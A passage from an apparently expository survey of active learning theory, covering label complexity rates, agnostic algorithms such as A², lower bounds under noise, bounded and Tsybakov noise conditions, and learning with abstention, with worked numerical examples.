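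| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite star tree | e^(−n) | 1/n | Intervals on the line |
| Infinite star tree, no infinite VCL tree | o(1/n), but possibly very close to 1/n | 1/n | Linear separators in two or more dimensions |
| Infinite VCL tree | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | All possible rules on the line |

Integer thresholds allow Littlestone trees of every finite depth but none of infinite depth. Once a path contains a − and a + to its right, only finitely many thresholds remain between them. A learner can therefore find the correct threshold with a number of labels that depends only on that threshold's location. After that, the only risk is that the unlabelled sample lacks a relevant case, and a larger sample can make this risk as small as desired.

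Intervals have an infinite star number but no infinite star tree. Some branch soon contains a case labeled +, which leaves two threshold problems with a combined star number of 4, so the tree cannot continue forever below that case. An error of order e^(−cn) falls to ε after about (1/c) ln(1/ε) labels, and c is small when the interval is narrow.

The o(1/n) rate for linear separators is consistent with the exponential savings on a uniform sphere, because the classification requires one learner to handle every distribution, including ones that resemble the infinite tree of Balcan and colleagues.

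The passive column assumes the best possible learner. A learner that returns any hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on its sample may do worse. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) reports Hanneke and Xu's finding that, without noise, the rate of such learners can also be (log n)/n.

The active rates apply to learners that fix the size of their unlabelled sample in advance. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether the classification also holds for a learner that knows the distribution of cases. Earlier work shows that if the learner may ask any yes-or-no question about its unlabelled cases, not just request labels, a rate of e^(−n) is possible for every class, such as linear separators, that has no infinite VCL tree.

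### Deciding when to stop

A learner that has received 300 negative answers cannot determine whether it should stop, so these guarantees may seem useless in practice. Hanneke partly accepts this criticism. He thinks such label counts help with designing algorithms, but not with predicting how many labels a particular application needs.

Checking the final hypothesis on separate random labels largely cancels the savings, as Yang, Hanneke and Carbonell (2011) note in *The Sample Complexity of Self-Verifying Bayesian Active Learning*. To confirm an error of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence, a learner needs about 3,000 random labels, even if its hypothesis gets them all right. Finding the interval of width 0.01 took only 321 labels. The learner cannot use the labels from its queries for this check because the queried cases are not a random sample.

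The criticism has less force when the label budget is fixed. A team that has paid for 500 labels will use them all, and it benefits from a better final hypothesis whether or not it can measure the improvement. The team can also limit the damage if active learning fails. The o(1/n) algorithm of Hanneke and colleagues uses a fifth of its labels to train an ordinary passive learner and includes the result in the final comparison, which keeps the error at most of order 1/n.

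A learner that must decide when to stop, such as one that questions people about a reward until it is sure enough, needs more information. Yang and colleagues show that a prior, a known probability distribution over which hypothesis is correct, is enough. For every class of finite VC dimension, a learner with a prior can stop by itself after an expected o(1/ε) labels, with an expected error of at most ε. In their general proof, the learner uses the prior to calculate in advance how many labels will bring the expected error down to ε, then requests that many.

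Their interval example shows how many labels a prior can save. Suppose the interval is empty with probability 1/2, and otherwise its width is uniform between 0 and 1. After n evenly spaced negative answers, any remaining interval has width at most 1/n, and such narrow intervals were unlikely to begin with, so the expected width is at most 1/(2n²). For ε = 0.000001, the learner can return the all-negative rule after about 700 negative answers. Without the prior, it would need about a million.

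The guarantee holds only on average over the prior, so it is only as reliable as the prior. An interval of width 0.0005 can lie between two neighbouring queries, and the learner then stops with 500 times its target error. Such intervals are rare under this prior, but if they are common in reality, the learner will regularly stop too early.

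## Learning when no hypothesis fits every label

In the agnostic setting, the best hypothesis in the class, h*, disagrees with a fraction ν of the labels. CAL discards h* as soon as it requests one of those labels.

In the earlier example of thresholds on [0, 1], suppose the best threshold is 0.5 and each label is independently wrong with probability 0.1. CAL makes about 18 queries over 10,000 cases, and the first wrong answer permanently removes the best threshold from the version space. Only about 16% of such runs have no wrong answers. An early wrong answer can ruin the result, as in binary search, but a late one adds very little error because the gap around 0.5 is already narrow.

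Querying the same point several times and taking the majority label would help if the errors were independent across queries, but the agnostic setting does not assume they are. The labeller may give the same wrong label every time, or the label may be right and h* wrong on that point. A learner in this setting has to tolerate some mistakes from every hypothesis, and discard one only when the labels show that another is better by more than chance could explain.

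### A² and overlapping error limits

A², the algorithm of Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, estimates how often each hypothesis is wrong. Hanneke credits it with the first real progress on the agnostic problem.

1. Start with V = H.
2. Draw unlabelled cases, skip those outside DIS(V), and request labels for the rest.
3. For each hypothesis h in V, use these labels to calculate a lower limit LB(h) and an upper limit UB(h) on its error rate inside DIS(V).
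4. Find the smallest upper limit, and discard every hypothesis whose lower limit is above it.
5. If P(DIS(V)) has fallen by half, return to step 2 with a fresh sample from the smaller region. Otherwise, enlarge the sample and repeat steps 3 and 4.
6. Stop when P(DIS(V)), multiplied by the difference between the smallest upper limit and the smallest lower limit, is at most ε. Return the hypothesis with the smallest upper limit.

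The algorithm can ignore cases outside the region because all the hypotheses in V give them the same labels and so make the same mistakes there. For any two members of V,

err(h) − err(h′) = P(DIS(V)) · [err_DIS(h) − err_DIS(h′)],

where err_DIS is the error rate inside the region. The hypothesis with the lowest error overall therefore also has the lowest error inside the region.

This is also why the learner keeps h*. It sets the limits wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of them are correct in every round. Then LB(h*) is at most the true error of h* in the region, which is at most the true error of any other h there, which is at most UB(h). Since the lower limit of h* is never above another hypothesis's upper limit, step 4 never removes h*. The argument assumes only that the pairs of case and label are independent draws from one distribution, so it holds whatever the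 source of the errors.

For example, let the class again contain 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds, with the best at 0.5 and one label in ten wrong at random. In each round, the learner needs to estimate every threshold's error rate to within 0.05. With n labels, the probability that any of the 1,000 estimates is off by more than 0.05 is at most 2,000·e^(−n/200). About 2,480 labels per round keep the total probability of such a miss over six rounds below δ = 0.05. A threshold can then survive only if its error inside the region is at most 0.2 above the best. A threshold that differs from the best one on a share q of the region has 0.8q more error there, so q is at most a quarter. The surviving thresholds therefore lie within a quarter of the region's length on either side of 0.5, and the region shrinks by at least half.

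After six rounds, the remaining thresholds have an error at most 0.00625 above the best, and the learner has used about 14,900 labels. Halving that gap again takes one more round, while a passive learner would have to double its sample. A² uses far more labels than CAL's 18 because it discards thresholds more cautiously, which makes its answer reliable, unlike CAL's.

The steady halving depends on the labels near 0.5 being as reliable as the rest, which is a case of bounded noise. If the labels close to the boundary were nearly random, the thresholds inside a small region would all have nearly the same error rate, and each round would need more labels than the last. In the worst case, the region A² samples from stops shrinking. Even then, as Hanneke notes, A² never converges significantly more slowly than a passive learner that picks the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes.

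### Comparing the errors of two fits

A² has to keep track of a set of hypotheses and two limits for each. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni published a method in 2007 that avoids this, and Hanneke writes that it set a new standard of simplicity for agnostic algorithms. It modifies the two-fit version of CAL to infer a label when one fit is much worse than the other, rather than when one is impossible.

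The learner keeps two lists, S for cases whose labels it has inferred and T for cases whose labels it has requested. When a new case x arrives, the learner proceeds as follows.

1. Among the hypotheses that agree with every label in S and label x as +, find the one with the fewest mistakes on T.
2. Do the same among those that label x as −.
3. Compare the error rates of these two hypotheses on S and T together. If they differ by more than a margin Δ, give x the label from the better fit and add it to S. If no hypothesis meets the conditions for one of the fits, use the label from the other.
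4. Otherwise, request the label of x and add it to T.

At the end, the learner returns the hypothesis that agrees with S and makes the fewest mistakes on T.

The margin has to exceed any difference that chance could plausibly produce. After n cases, if the two fits have error rates e₁ and e₂, it is of order

√(d ln n/n) · (√e₁ + √e₂) + d ln n/n.

For thresholds, with 10,000 cases, error rates of about 0.1 and the constants set to 1, the margin is about 0.02, or 200 mistakes in 10,000. Suppose, as before, that one label in ten is wrong at random. The best threshold is at 0.5, so it labels a new case at 0.6 as +. A threshold that labels this case − must be above 0.6, which adds about 0.08 to the error rate. That is four times the margin, so the learner infers +. For a case at 0.51, the added error is only 0.008, which is below the margin, so the learner asks for the label. By this stage it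 is asking about the cases within 0.025 of the boundary, or one in twenty. If the fits make no mistakes, only the second term of the margin remains, which is about 0.0009.

Some labels in S may be wrong, which complicates the proof that h* survives. When h* is wrong about a case, the learner may well infer the same wrong label. S and T together are then no longer a random sample of labelled cases, so the usual error bounds do not apply to them directly.

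Suppose h* agrees with every label in S, and the learner now infers + for a case that h* labels −. Since h* was a candidate for the − fit, that fit makes no more mistakes than h* does, so the + fit must beat h* by more than Δ on the combined list. Both h* and the + fit agree with every label in S, so replacing those labels with the true ones would add the same number of mistakes to each. The + fit would therefore also beat h* by more than Δ on a correctly labelled random sample. But Δ is set so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this happens only if the + fit has a lower true error than h*. No hypothesis in the class does, so with that probability the learner can't have inferred a label that contradicts h*.

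The inferred labels may thus be wrong, but they are the labels h* would give, and the learner's goal is only to match h*. The method has to find the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes subject to constraints, which is computationally hard for many hypothesis classes. Like CAL, however, it never needs more labels than the standard bound for passive learning.

### How θ enters the agnostic bounds

The disagreement coefficient θ bounded CAL's queries because hypotheses that fit the labels lie in a small ball around h*. With noise, the ball can't shrink to nothing. Wherever h and h* differ, one of them is wrong, so

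P[h(x) ≠ h*(x)] ≤ err(h) + err(h*).

If the surviving hypotheses have errors of at most ν + r, they lie within 2ν + r of h*, so their region of disagreement has probability at most θ·(2ν + r). As the learner improves, r falls, but this bound levels off at about p = 2θν.

The label count follows from asking how precisely the learner has to measure errors inside a region of probability p. To bring the overall error within ε of the best, it has to compare error rates inside the region to within ε/p. Estimating a rate to within a given precision takes a number of labels proportional to one over the precision squared, with a factor of d because the estimates must hold for the whole class. This gives

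d·(p/ε)² = 4θ²·d·ν²/ε².

Hanneke's 2007 analysis of A² gives a bound of this form, θ²·d·(ν²/ε² + 1) up to logarithmic factors. The 1 accounts for the labels still needed when ν = 0. Hanneke recounts that in separate work that year he extended another measure, the teaching dimension, to noisy labels. This measure is based on how many labelled examples it takes to single out one hypothesis, and its bounds also improved on passive learning in many cases, but not all.

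One factor of θ comes from treating every label in the region as if it were a coin flip, which is too pessimistic. Since h* errs on a share ν of all cases, its error rate inside the region is at most ν/p, which is 1/(2θ). Small rates are easier to estimate. With n labels, the standard deviation of an estimated rate q is about √(q/n). Setting q = ν/p and requiring a standard deviation of ε/p gives

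n = νp/ε² = 2θν²/ε²,

again times d for the whole class. The margin of Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni uses this effect through the square roots of the error rates, and their label bound is of order θ·d·(ν²/ε² + 1), up to logarithms. Later analyses refined the logarithms and kept the leading term θ·d·ν²/ε².

For a passive learner the region is the whole distribution, so p = 1 and the same calculation gives d·ν/ε². Adding the d/ε labels that passive learning needs even without noise gives d·(ν/ε² + 1/ε). If ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, passive learning needs about 1,100d labels and active learning about 100θd, ignoring constants and logarithms. Thresholds have θ = 2, so learning them actively takes about 200d labels, less than a fifth of what passive learning needs. At θ = 11 the two label counts are equal. Planes through the centre of a sphere in 100 dimensions have a θ of about 25, so this bound shows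 no advantage for active learning, although its savings on these planes are exponential when there is no noise.

A large θ removes the advantage of active learning, but it does not raise the active label count far above the passive one. The probability p can't exceed 1, whatever θ is, so νp/ε² is at most ν/ε².

When ν is no larger than ε, the term ν²/ε² is at most 1 and the bound is of order θ·d, up to logarithms, so a little noise doesn't remove the exponential savings. Hanneke and Yang's version of this result holds for every distribution, with the star number s in place of θ. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) applies it to a learner that needs a low error on each of k distributions. The simplest method learns on the average of the k distributions with a target error of ε/k, because an error above ε on any one of them would raise the average above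 ε/k. About s·d labels are then enough, up to powers of log(1/ε). But the method works only if ν is at most about ε/k. For ten distributions and ε = 0.01, this means the best hypothesis can make at most about one mistake per thousand cases.

### Telling a biased coin from its opposite

Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, showed that no algorithm can avoid the ν²/ε² that appears in the upper bounds. His argument reduces learning to deciding which way a coin is biased.

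Suppose one case makes up 21% of the distribution and its label varies. It is + either 52.4% or 47.6% of the time, and the learner does not know which. All the other cases are easy. One hypothesis labels this case + and another labels it −. The better hypothesis is wrong on 47.6% of the case's occurrences, for an overall error of ν = 0.1, and the worse one is wrong on 52.4%, for an overall error of just over 0.11. A learner with ε = 0.01 therefore has to pick the better one.

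The active learner knows which case is difficult and can use every query on it, but each answer is only one flip of a nearly fair coin. It needs about 1,170 flips to identify the bias with 95% confidence. A passive learner needs about 5,600 random labels, because only 21% of them concern the difficult case. Choosing the queries therefore saves only the labels that a passive learner would use on easy cases.

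In general, the uncertain case has probability about 2ν, and the coin's probability of heads differs from one half by a bias γ of about ε/(4ν). The number of flips needed to tell the two biases apart is proportional to 1/γ², and hence to ν²/ε². For ν = 0.1, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the bias ten times smaller and requires about a hundred times as many labels.

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) added the factor d, raising the lower bound to order d·ν²/ε². Its proof divides the uncertain probability among about d cases that the class shatters and labels each case by flipping a separate biased coin. The learner has to work out which way most of the coins are biased, and the flips of one coin carry no information about the others.

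The same problem can arise with a perfectly consistent labeller. Suppose the 21% consists of many different cases, each with a fixed and correct label, and 52.4% of these labels are + in no pattern that the hypothesis class can express. The labels of randomly queried cases would then look just like flips of the coin. A class that is too simple for the true rule can therefore require as many labels as careless labelling does.

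So for any fixed ν above zero, the worst-case number of labels in both active and passive learning grows with 1/ε² once ε is small. This answers the question behind A², which was whether exponential savings are possible with no assumption about the noise. For classes and distributions with a small θ, they are possible down to errors of about ν, but not much below that. Avoiding the lower bound requires a noise condition that rules out such coins.

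### A leading term without θ

The lower bound d·ν²/ε² contains no θ, but all the earlier general upper bounds multiplied it by θ or a similar factor. For classes where that factor is large, nobody knew whether active learning could improve on passive learning when no hypothesis is perfect. Hanneke (2025) settled the question in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* with a new algorithm whose label bound, for any class, has no such factor in its leading term. That term is always smaller than the label count of passive learning, by a factor proportional to ν, and he proves it is the best possible.

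Multiplying the passive term d·ν/ε² by ν gives d·ν²/ε², the same order as the lower bound from the coins. In the example with ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the leading term is about 100d whether θ is 2 or 200. The gain over passive learning is a factor of about 1/ν, so it is modest when the best hypothesis is poor. It is about a hundredfold at ν = 0.01 but only about threefold at ν = 0.3, where constant factors could cancel it.

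A later paper on passive learning gives an idea of the technique. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, write that the 2025 work relies on "adaptively isolating variance regions" and on gradually pruning the class. They use a similar strategy to remove a logarithmic factor from the passive bound under Tsybakov noise, a condition that limits how many labels can be close to coin flips. The gap had been open for twenty years. Their own method runs in rounds:

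1. Keep the hypotheses whose error on the part of the case space still under study is close to the lowest.
2. Among these, look for two that have nearly the same error but disagree about many cases.
3. Move all the cases on which they disagree into a separate, noisy region, and repeat until no such pair is left.
4. Take the noisy region as the new area of study and start again, accepting a higher level of noise.

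Finally, the learner returns a hypothesis that does well enough in each of the resulting regions. The learner separates these regions because a large disagreement between two equally good hypotheses is a sign of noise. Each is right about half the time where they differ, so the labels there give little evidence for one over the other. Outside the noisy region, good hypotheses differ on few cases relative to the gap in their errors, so the learner needs far fewer labels to rank them.

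A short calculation suggests how such a separation could remove θ from an active learner's bound. Two hypotheses with errors close to ν can disagree on at most about 2ν of the cases, since one of them is wrong on each. If the learner only had to determine the labels in that region, to within ε overall, it would need about d·(2ν/ε)² = 4d·ν²/ε² labels. A² samples a larger region, up to 2θν, because that region combines the disagreements of all the surviving hypotheses, including those that differ from h* on only a tiny set of cases. The calculation covers only one pair, but a class can contain many, and a full proof along these lines has to keep the total probability of their regions on the order of ν.

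The 2025 paper determined what Hanneke and colleagues call the "first-order query complexity", the leading term that dominates as ε shrinks while ν stays fixed. This term is zero when ν = 0, but a learner still needs labels to find the correct hypothesis. For example, if an interval may lie in any of 999 slots and ε = 0.001, finding it takes at least 949 labels, even though every label is correct. A guarantee for all problems with a best error of at most ν must also cover these noise-free problems, so its remaining terms must be at least of order 1/ε for intervals and for every other class with an infinite star number.

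The table compares these quantities for intervals (d = 2), omitting constants and logarithms. The last column gives the number of labels needed to find a hidden interval.

| Best error ν | Target ε | Passive learning, d(ν/ε² + 1/ε) | Leading term, dν²/ε² | Search, 1/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2,200 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 202,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 22,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
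| 0 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

In the second row, noise accounts for nearly all the labels, and an active learner might achieve a tenfold saving on a class for which the noise-free theory predicts almost none. In the third row, the search term is five times the leading term. For intervals and ε = 0.001, the two terms are equal at a ν of about 0.022. Below that, the number of labels depends mainly on how hard the positive cases are to find, so the star number and the disagreement coefficient matter as much as they did without noise.

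## How the kind of noise sets the number of labels

Two problems with the same best error ν can need very different numbers of labels. In the earlier examples, ν was 0.1 both for thresholds with one label in ten wrong at random and for the coins behind the ν²/ε² lower bound, but only the thresholds allowed exponential savings. As Hanneke noted in 2011, a bound that describes the noise only by ν must also hold for the coins, so it can't show the savings for the thresholds. A sharper bound has to account for how random each case's label is.

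### Random errors around a correct rule

Let η(x) be the probability that the label of case x is +. The rule that gives every case its more likely label has the lowest error of any rule, in H or not. The two noise conditions below require H to contain this rule, which is then the best hypothesis h*. Another hypothesis does worse than h* only on cases where they differ, and its extra error on each such case is |2η(x) − 1|, the gap between the two label probabilities. For example, predicting − at x adds 0.8 to the error rate there if 90% of the labels at x are +, but only 0.02 if 51% are +.

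Bounded noise, also called Massart noise, sets a minimum gap between η(x) and 1/2. For some β below 1/2, every case has η(x) ≤ β or η(x) ≥ 1 − β, so a label contradicts h* with probability at most β. If the best threshold is 0.5 and one label in ten is wrong at random, then η(x) is 0.1 to the left of 0.5 and 0.9 to the right, and β = 0.1. The coin that lands + 52.4% of the time also has bounded noise, with β = 0.476. But the lower bound uses coins closer to fair as ε shrinks, and no single β below 1/2 holds for all of them.

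Sometimes no hypothesis in H fits all the labels, even though the labels are not random. In the earlier CAL example, the learner had to fit an interval using thresholds. Every label was fixed, so η(x) was always 0 or 1, yet even the best threshold made mistakes. This is not bounded noise, because H does not contain the interval. More labels for the same points or nearby ones would only confirm the interval pattern, which no threshold can match.

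Having the correct rule in H is not enough for exponential savings, since the coin problem also meets that requirement. Hanneke and Yang call the noise benign when the correct rule is in H and the only other condition is that h* has an error of at most ν. They prove that dν²/ε² + min(s, d/ε) labels suffice, up to logarithmic factors. So the leading term for benign noise was already free of θ in 2014, and Hanneke's 2025 result extended this to classes that do not contain the correct rule.

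### What bounded noise costs

In the agnostic setting, the region of disagreement may stop shrinking. Under bounded noise, each case on which a hypothesis differs from h* adds at least 1 − 2β to its error. A hypothesis whose error is r above that of h* can therefore differ from h* on at most a fraction r/(1 − 2β) of cases, which is 1.25r for β = 0.1 and 5r for β = 0.4. The region of disagreement has probability at most θ times this fraction, so it shrinks to zero as r does. If θ is bounded, the savings remain exponential.

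A learner can also turn the noisy problem into a noise-free one, an idea that Hanneke and Yang trace to Kääriäinen. Whenever CAL wants a label, the learner requests labels for that case until it is clear which one is more common, and gives CAL the more common one. After k labels, the more common one leads by about (1 − 2β)k, while chance moves the lead by about √k. The lead becomes clear once k is well above

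1/(1 − 2β)²,

which is about 1.6 for β = 0.1 and 25 for β = 0.4.

In practice the learner can stop querying a case when one label is far enough ahead. To keep the chance of error below one in a thousand, it needs a lead of 4 if β = 0.1, which takes 5 labels on average, and a lead of 18 if β = 0.4, which takes about 90. The threshold example, in which CAL queried 18 of 10,000 cases, would then need about 90 labels in all for β = 0.1 and about 1,600 for β = 0.4. The number of labels per case does not depend on ε, so the total still grows only logarithmically, apart from the slightly larger lead needed to keep a longer run free of mistakes.

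This calculation assumes that each new label for a case is an independent draw, but asking again may just produce the same answer. Hanneke and Yang therefore use labels of nearby cases. They show how to divide the cases into cells, without knowing h*, so that h* gives nearly all the cases in most cells the same label. For thresholds the cells could be short intervals, of which only the one around the boundary contains cases of both kinds. The learner requests labels for different cases in a cell until the majority is clear. Their bound for bounded noise is

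[1/(1 − 2β)²] · min{s, (1 − 2β)d/ε},

up to powers of log(d/(εδ)). They also prove a lower bound with the same factor 1/(1 − 2β)². If s is finite, the savings are exponential for every distribution of cases.

But noise reduces the advantage over passive learning. The passive label count grows by a factor of only 1/(1 − 2β), because predicting the less likely label adds little error when the two labels are almost equally likely. At β = 0.4, passive learning needs about 5 times as many labels as without noise, and active learning about 25 times as many. For intervals of width at least 0.001, s is about 2,000. With ε = 0.0005 and no noise, d/ε is 4,000, so the bounds allow some savings. With β = 0.4, (1 − 2β)d/ε is only 800, and the savings disappear.

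### Labels that become uncertain gradually

Under bounded noise, η(x) has to jump from β or less to 1 − β or more where the correct label changes. People's answers often become uncertain gradually instead. Tsybakov noise allows this, but limits how many cases can be close to a coin flip. H must contain h*, and for every τ > 0,

P(|η(x) − 1/2| ≤ τ) ≤ a′ · τ^(α/(1−α)).

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and a′ is a constant that depends on α and a second parameter a. A larger α means fewer cases with nearly random labels, and bounded noise is the limit as α approaches 1.

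For example, suppose the cases are uniform on [0, 1] and x has the label + with probability x. The best threshold is 1/2, and η(x) is within τ of 1/2 when x is between 1/2 − τ and 1/2 + τ. This interval has probability 2τ, so the exponent is 1 and α = 1/2.

A threshold at distance t from 0.5 has an error t² above the best, since the gap grows steadily from 0 to 2t over that distance. For ε = 0.001, the learner must get within about 0.032 of the boundary. The gap there is about 0.063, and detecting it takes on the order of 1/(4ε) = 250 labels. The active label count therefore grows as 1/ε. Only a fraction of about √ε of a passive learner's labels fall this close to the boundary, so its count grows as 1/ε^1.5.

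Hanneke and Yang prove bounds for every class of finite VC dimension. For α up to 1/2, the number of labels is of order

a² · d · (1/ε)^(2−2α),

and for α above 1/2 it is at most of order

a² · d · (1/ε)^(2−2α) · min{s/d, 1/(a^(1/α) ε)}^(2α−1),

in both cases up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bounds grow with the same powers of 1/ε. Passive learning needs about a · d · (1/ε)^(2−α). The table gives the powers of 1/ε alone for ε = 0.001, leaving out constants, d and logarithms. Its first column describes how far η(x) is from 1/2 at a distance t from a threshold.

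| Distance of η(x) from 1/2 | α | Passive | Active, finite s | Active, infinite s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never below a fixed minimum (bounded noise) | Limit of 1 | 1,000 | Logarithmic only | 1,000 |
| Grows like √t | 2/3 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Grows like t | 1/2 | 32,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Grows like t² | 1/3 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

For every α strictly between 0 and 1, active learning needs fewer labels than passive learning once ε is small enough. This holds even for intervals, where active learning saves almost no labels in the worst case without noise. The savings appear because noise increases the number of labels needed for passive learning more than the number needed for active learning. Noise doesn't make intervals easier to learn, since the last column never falls below 1,000.

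The result was new for classes with an infinite star number s, for which the best earlier worst-case bounds were no better than the passive one. Castro and Nowak had already shown that an algorithm given the noise parameters can learn thresholds with fewer labels than passive learning. In 2011, Hanneke proved that A², which does not need those parameters, also improves on passive learning whenever θ is finite.

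### Why the star number stops mattering

For α up to 1/2, the bound does not contain s, so all classes with the same VC dimension need about the same number of labels. The search through slots from the noise-free theory gives a rough explanation. Let the labels in a slot have a gap of g. Misjudging the slot matters only if it holds at least ε/g of the cases, and settling it takes about 1/g² labels. Tsybakov's condition limits the cases with a gap of g or less to a share of about g^(α/(1−α)), so there is room for about g^(1/(1−α))/ε such slots. For ε = 0.001 this gives:

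| Gap g | Labels per slot | Slots, α = 2/3 | Total labels, α = 2/3 | Slots, α = 1/3 | Total labels, α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 32 | 3,200 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | None | 0 | 1 | 10,000 |

With α = 2/3, the learner uses most of its labels to search many slots whose labels are reliable, and a class with a small star number avoids that search. With α = 1/3, the noisiest slot requires the most labels. There can be only one such slot, so the number of slots the class could distinguish makes no difference.

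A learner gets these totals only if it avoids spending 10,000 labels on every case it looks at. Some cases are not worth settling. If 5% of cases have labels that are + 50.5% of the time, settling one of them with 95% confidence takes about 27,000 labels, while getting all of them wrong adds only 0.0005 to the error. Hanneke and Yang therefore limit the number of labels the learner may spend on a case. The learner drops a case if the majority in its cell is still unclear at the limit. The limit starts high and falls as the learner works through more cases, so it examines a few cases thoroughly and many only briefly. Finally, it runs CAL on the settled cases, separately for each level of noise. This step matters only if s is finite.

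The savings depend on Tsybakov's condition itself. Many earlier analyses used only one of its consequences, the Bernstein condition, which requires that a hypothesis in H whose error exceeds the best by r differ from h* on at most a · r^α of the cases. Hanneke and Yang show that the two conditions lead to different label counts for active learning, although the counts for passive learning are the same up to a logarithmic factor. With α = 1/3 and ε = 0.001, the Bernstein condition allows ten slots that each hold a tenth of the cases, all with a gap of 0.01. Checking them takes about 100,000 labels, as many as passive learning needs. Tsybakov's condition excludes this example because nearly all the labels in it are close to coin flips.

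### Letting the learner refuse to classify

Noise conditions are assumptions about the labeller, and a learner cannot easily check them. Another way to avoid the cost of coin flips is to let the classifier refuse difficult cases. Chow's error, which dates from 1970, charges slightly less for a refusal than the 1/2 that a random guess would cost:

err_γ(h) = P[h answers and is wrong] + (1/2 − γ) · P[h refuses].

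With γ = 0.01, Chow's error counts a refusal as 0.49 of a mistake. The learner aims for a Chow's error at most ε above the ordinary error of h*, which has to answer every case. It refuses where the labels themselves are nearly random, so more of them would hardly help, whereas the error-free classifiers of El-Yaniv and Wiener refuse when they have too few labels to be sure.

A single case x shows why this saves labels. The learner estimates η(x) until its range of plausible values is at most γ wide. If the range includes 1/2, the true η(x) is within γ of 1/2, so h* is wrong on x at least 1/2 − γ of the time, and the penalty for refusing is no larger. If the range does not include 1/2, the learner predicts the more likely label. For γ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, about 385 labels are enough, however small ε is. If x were labeled + 50.1% of the time, finding its more likely label would take about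 680,000 labels.

In *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022), Zhu and Nowak credit Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021) with the first proof that the option to abstain gives exponential savings in general.

The method works whether or not H contains the correct rule, and it needs on the order of θ · d/γ² labels, times powers of log(1/ε). But the algorithm must track a version space and repeatedly find the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes, which is computationally hard even for linear classifiers.

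Zhu and Nowak avoid this by replacing hypotheses with regression functions, each of which estimates η(x) for every case. They make three assumptions. The set F of functions contains the true η, its pseudo-dimension p (the counterpart of the VC dimension for functions with numerical values) is finite, and the learner can find the function in F with the smallest squared error on weighted data. The algorithm runs in rounds, each twice as long as the one before:

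1. Find the function that fits the labels so far with the smallest squared error.
2. Keep every function in F whose squared error is not much larger.
3. For each new case x, take the lowest and highest values that the remaining functions give to η(x).
4. If this range lies within γ of 1/2, refuse the case and don't request its label.
5. If the range does not include 1/2, predict the more likely label and don't request it.
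6. Otherwise, request the label.

With γ = 0.1, the algorithm refuses a case with the range 0.45 to 0.57, predicts + for 0.55 to 0.8, and requests a label for 0.45 to 0.7. It queries only when the remaining functions differ by more than γ about a case, so this is a form of disagreement-based learning that ignores small disagreements. The number of labels is of order

(θ_F · p/γ²) · log²(θ_F · p/(εγ)) · log(θ_F · p/(εγδ)),

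where θ_F is a disagreement coefficient for numerical values. It measures how often functions that are close to η on average can still differ from it by more than a set amount. For linear functions of k features, θ_F is at most k under every distribution, whereas the ordinary θ of linear separators can be as large as 1/ε.

The logarithms make the bound large at moderate accuracy. With θ_F = p = 10, γ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the constant set to 1, the bound is 32 million labels for ε = 0.001, more than the 10 million given by the simple passive figure d/ε². For ε = 0.000001, the bound is about 100 million and the passive figure is 10 trillion. A passive learner that may also refuse to predict needs far fewer than 10 trillion labels. According to *Interactive Machine Learning*, its error falls as 1/(nγ) with n labels, so the number it needs still grows with 1/ε.

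Zhu and Nowak need no limit on the noise, but they assume that F contains η, which is a strong restriction. Suppose the cases lie on a circle and η is a linear function of position. If a line cuts off an arc with a thousandth of the cases, η on that arc can exceed 1/2 by at most about 0.0000025, because a linear function that stays between 0 and 1 on the whole circle can't rise faster. The assumption rules out a tiny arc with reliable labels, which is what made lines hard to learn without noise. *Interactive Machine Learning* lets η lie outside F if some function in F is within κ of it everywhere, but the guarantee holds only if κ is at most ε.

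### Whether a refusal counts as success

Abstention changes the learner's goal, so it does not contradict the ν²/ε² lower bound. In the coin problem with ν = 0.1, a learner with γ = 0.05 can abstain on the uncertain 21% of cases. Abstaining adds 0.0945 to its error, whereas the better hypothesis's mistakes on those cases would add 0.1. The learner therefore meets its target after about 1,540 labels, however small ε is, without finding out which hypothesis is better. This does not help someone who needs an answer on those cases.

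The comparison also favours the learner, because only the learner, and not h*, may refuse to predict. If the learner had to match the best classifier that can refuse, the savings would disappear, because it would have to decide whether η(x) is just above or just below 1/2 + γ, which again takes on the order of 1/ε² labels. *Interactive Machine Learning* calls this stricter comparison unreasonable, since by then the learner already knows which label is more likely and can safely predict it.

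Part of the guarantee carries over to the ordinary goal. Zhu and Nowak's classifier refuses only cases where η(x) really is within γ of 1/2. Replacing each refusal with a random guess therefore adds at most

γ · P(|η(x) − 1/2| ≤ γ)

to the error. Under bounded noise with γ below 1/2 − β, it never refuses, and nothing is lost. In the example where η(x) = x, the addition is 2γ². Choosing γ = 0.022 keeps it below 0.001, and 1/γ² is then about 2/ε, the same growth that Hanneke and Yang found for α = 1/2. To choose γ this way, however, the learner has to know the noise parameters.

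Refusing also helps with cases whose labels are exact coin flips. Both predictions are equally good for these cases, so the choice doesn't affect the final error, but a problem with a large share of them violates Tsybakov's condition. A learner that queries every case it cannot settle keeps requesting their labels. Zhu and Nowak prove that for any sufficiently large budget of B labels, there is a problem on which every such learner's expected error exceeds the best by at least order 1/B, while their learner reaches ε.

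In the medical example, cases on which the classifier abstains go to a human expert. The label count covers only training, so it leaves out this work. If the labels of a fifth of all cases are nearly random, the expert may have to judge a fifth of all future cases. If the randomness comes from disagreement among experts, another opinion will not settle those cases.

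## Query rules that need fewer labels, and versions that can be computed

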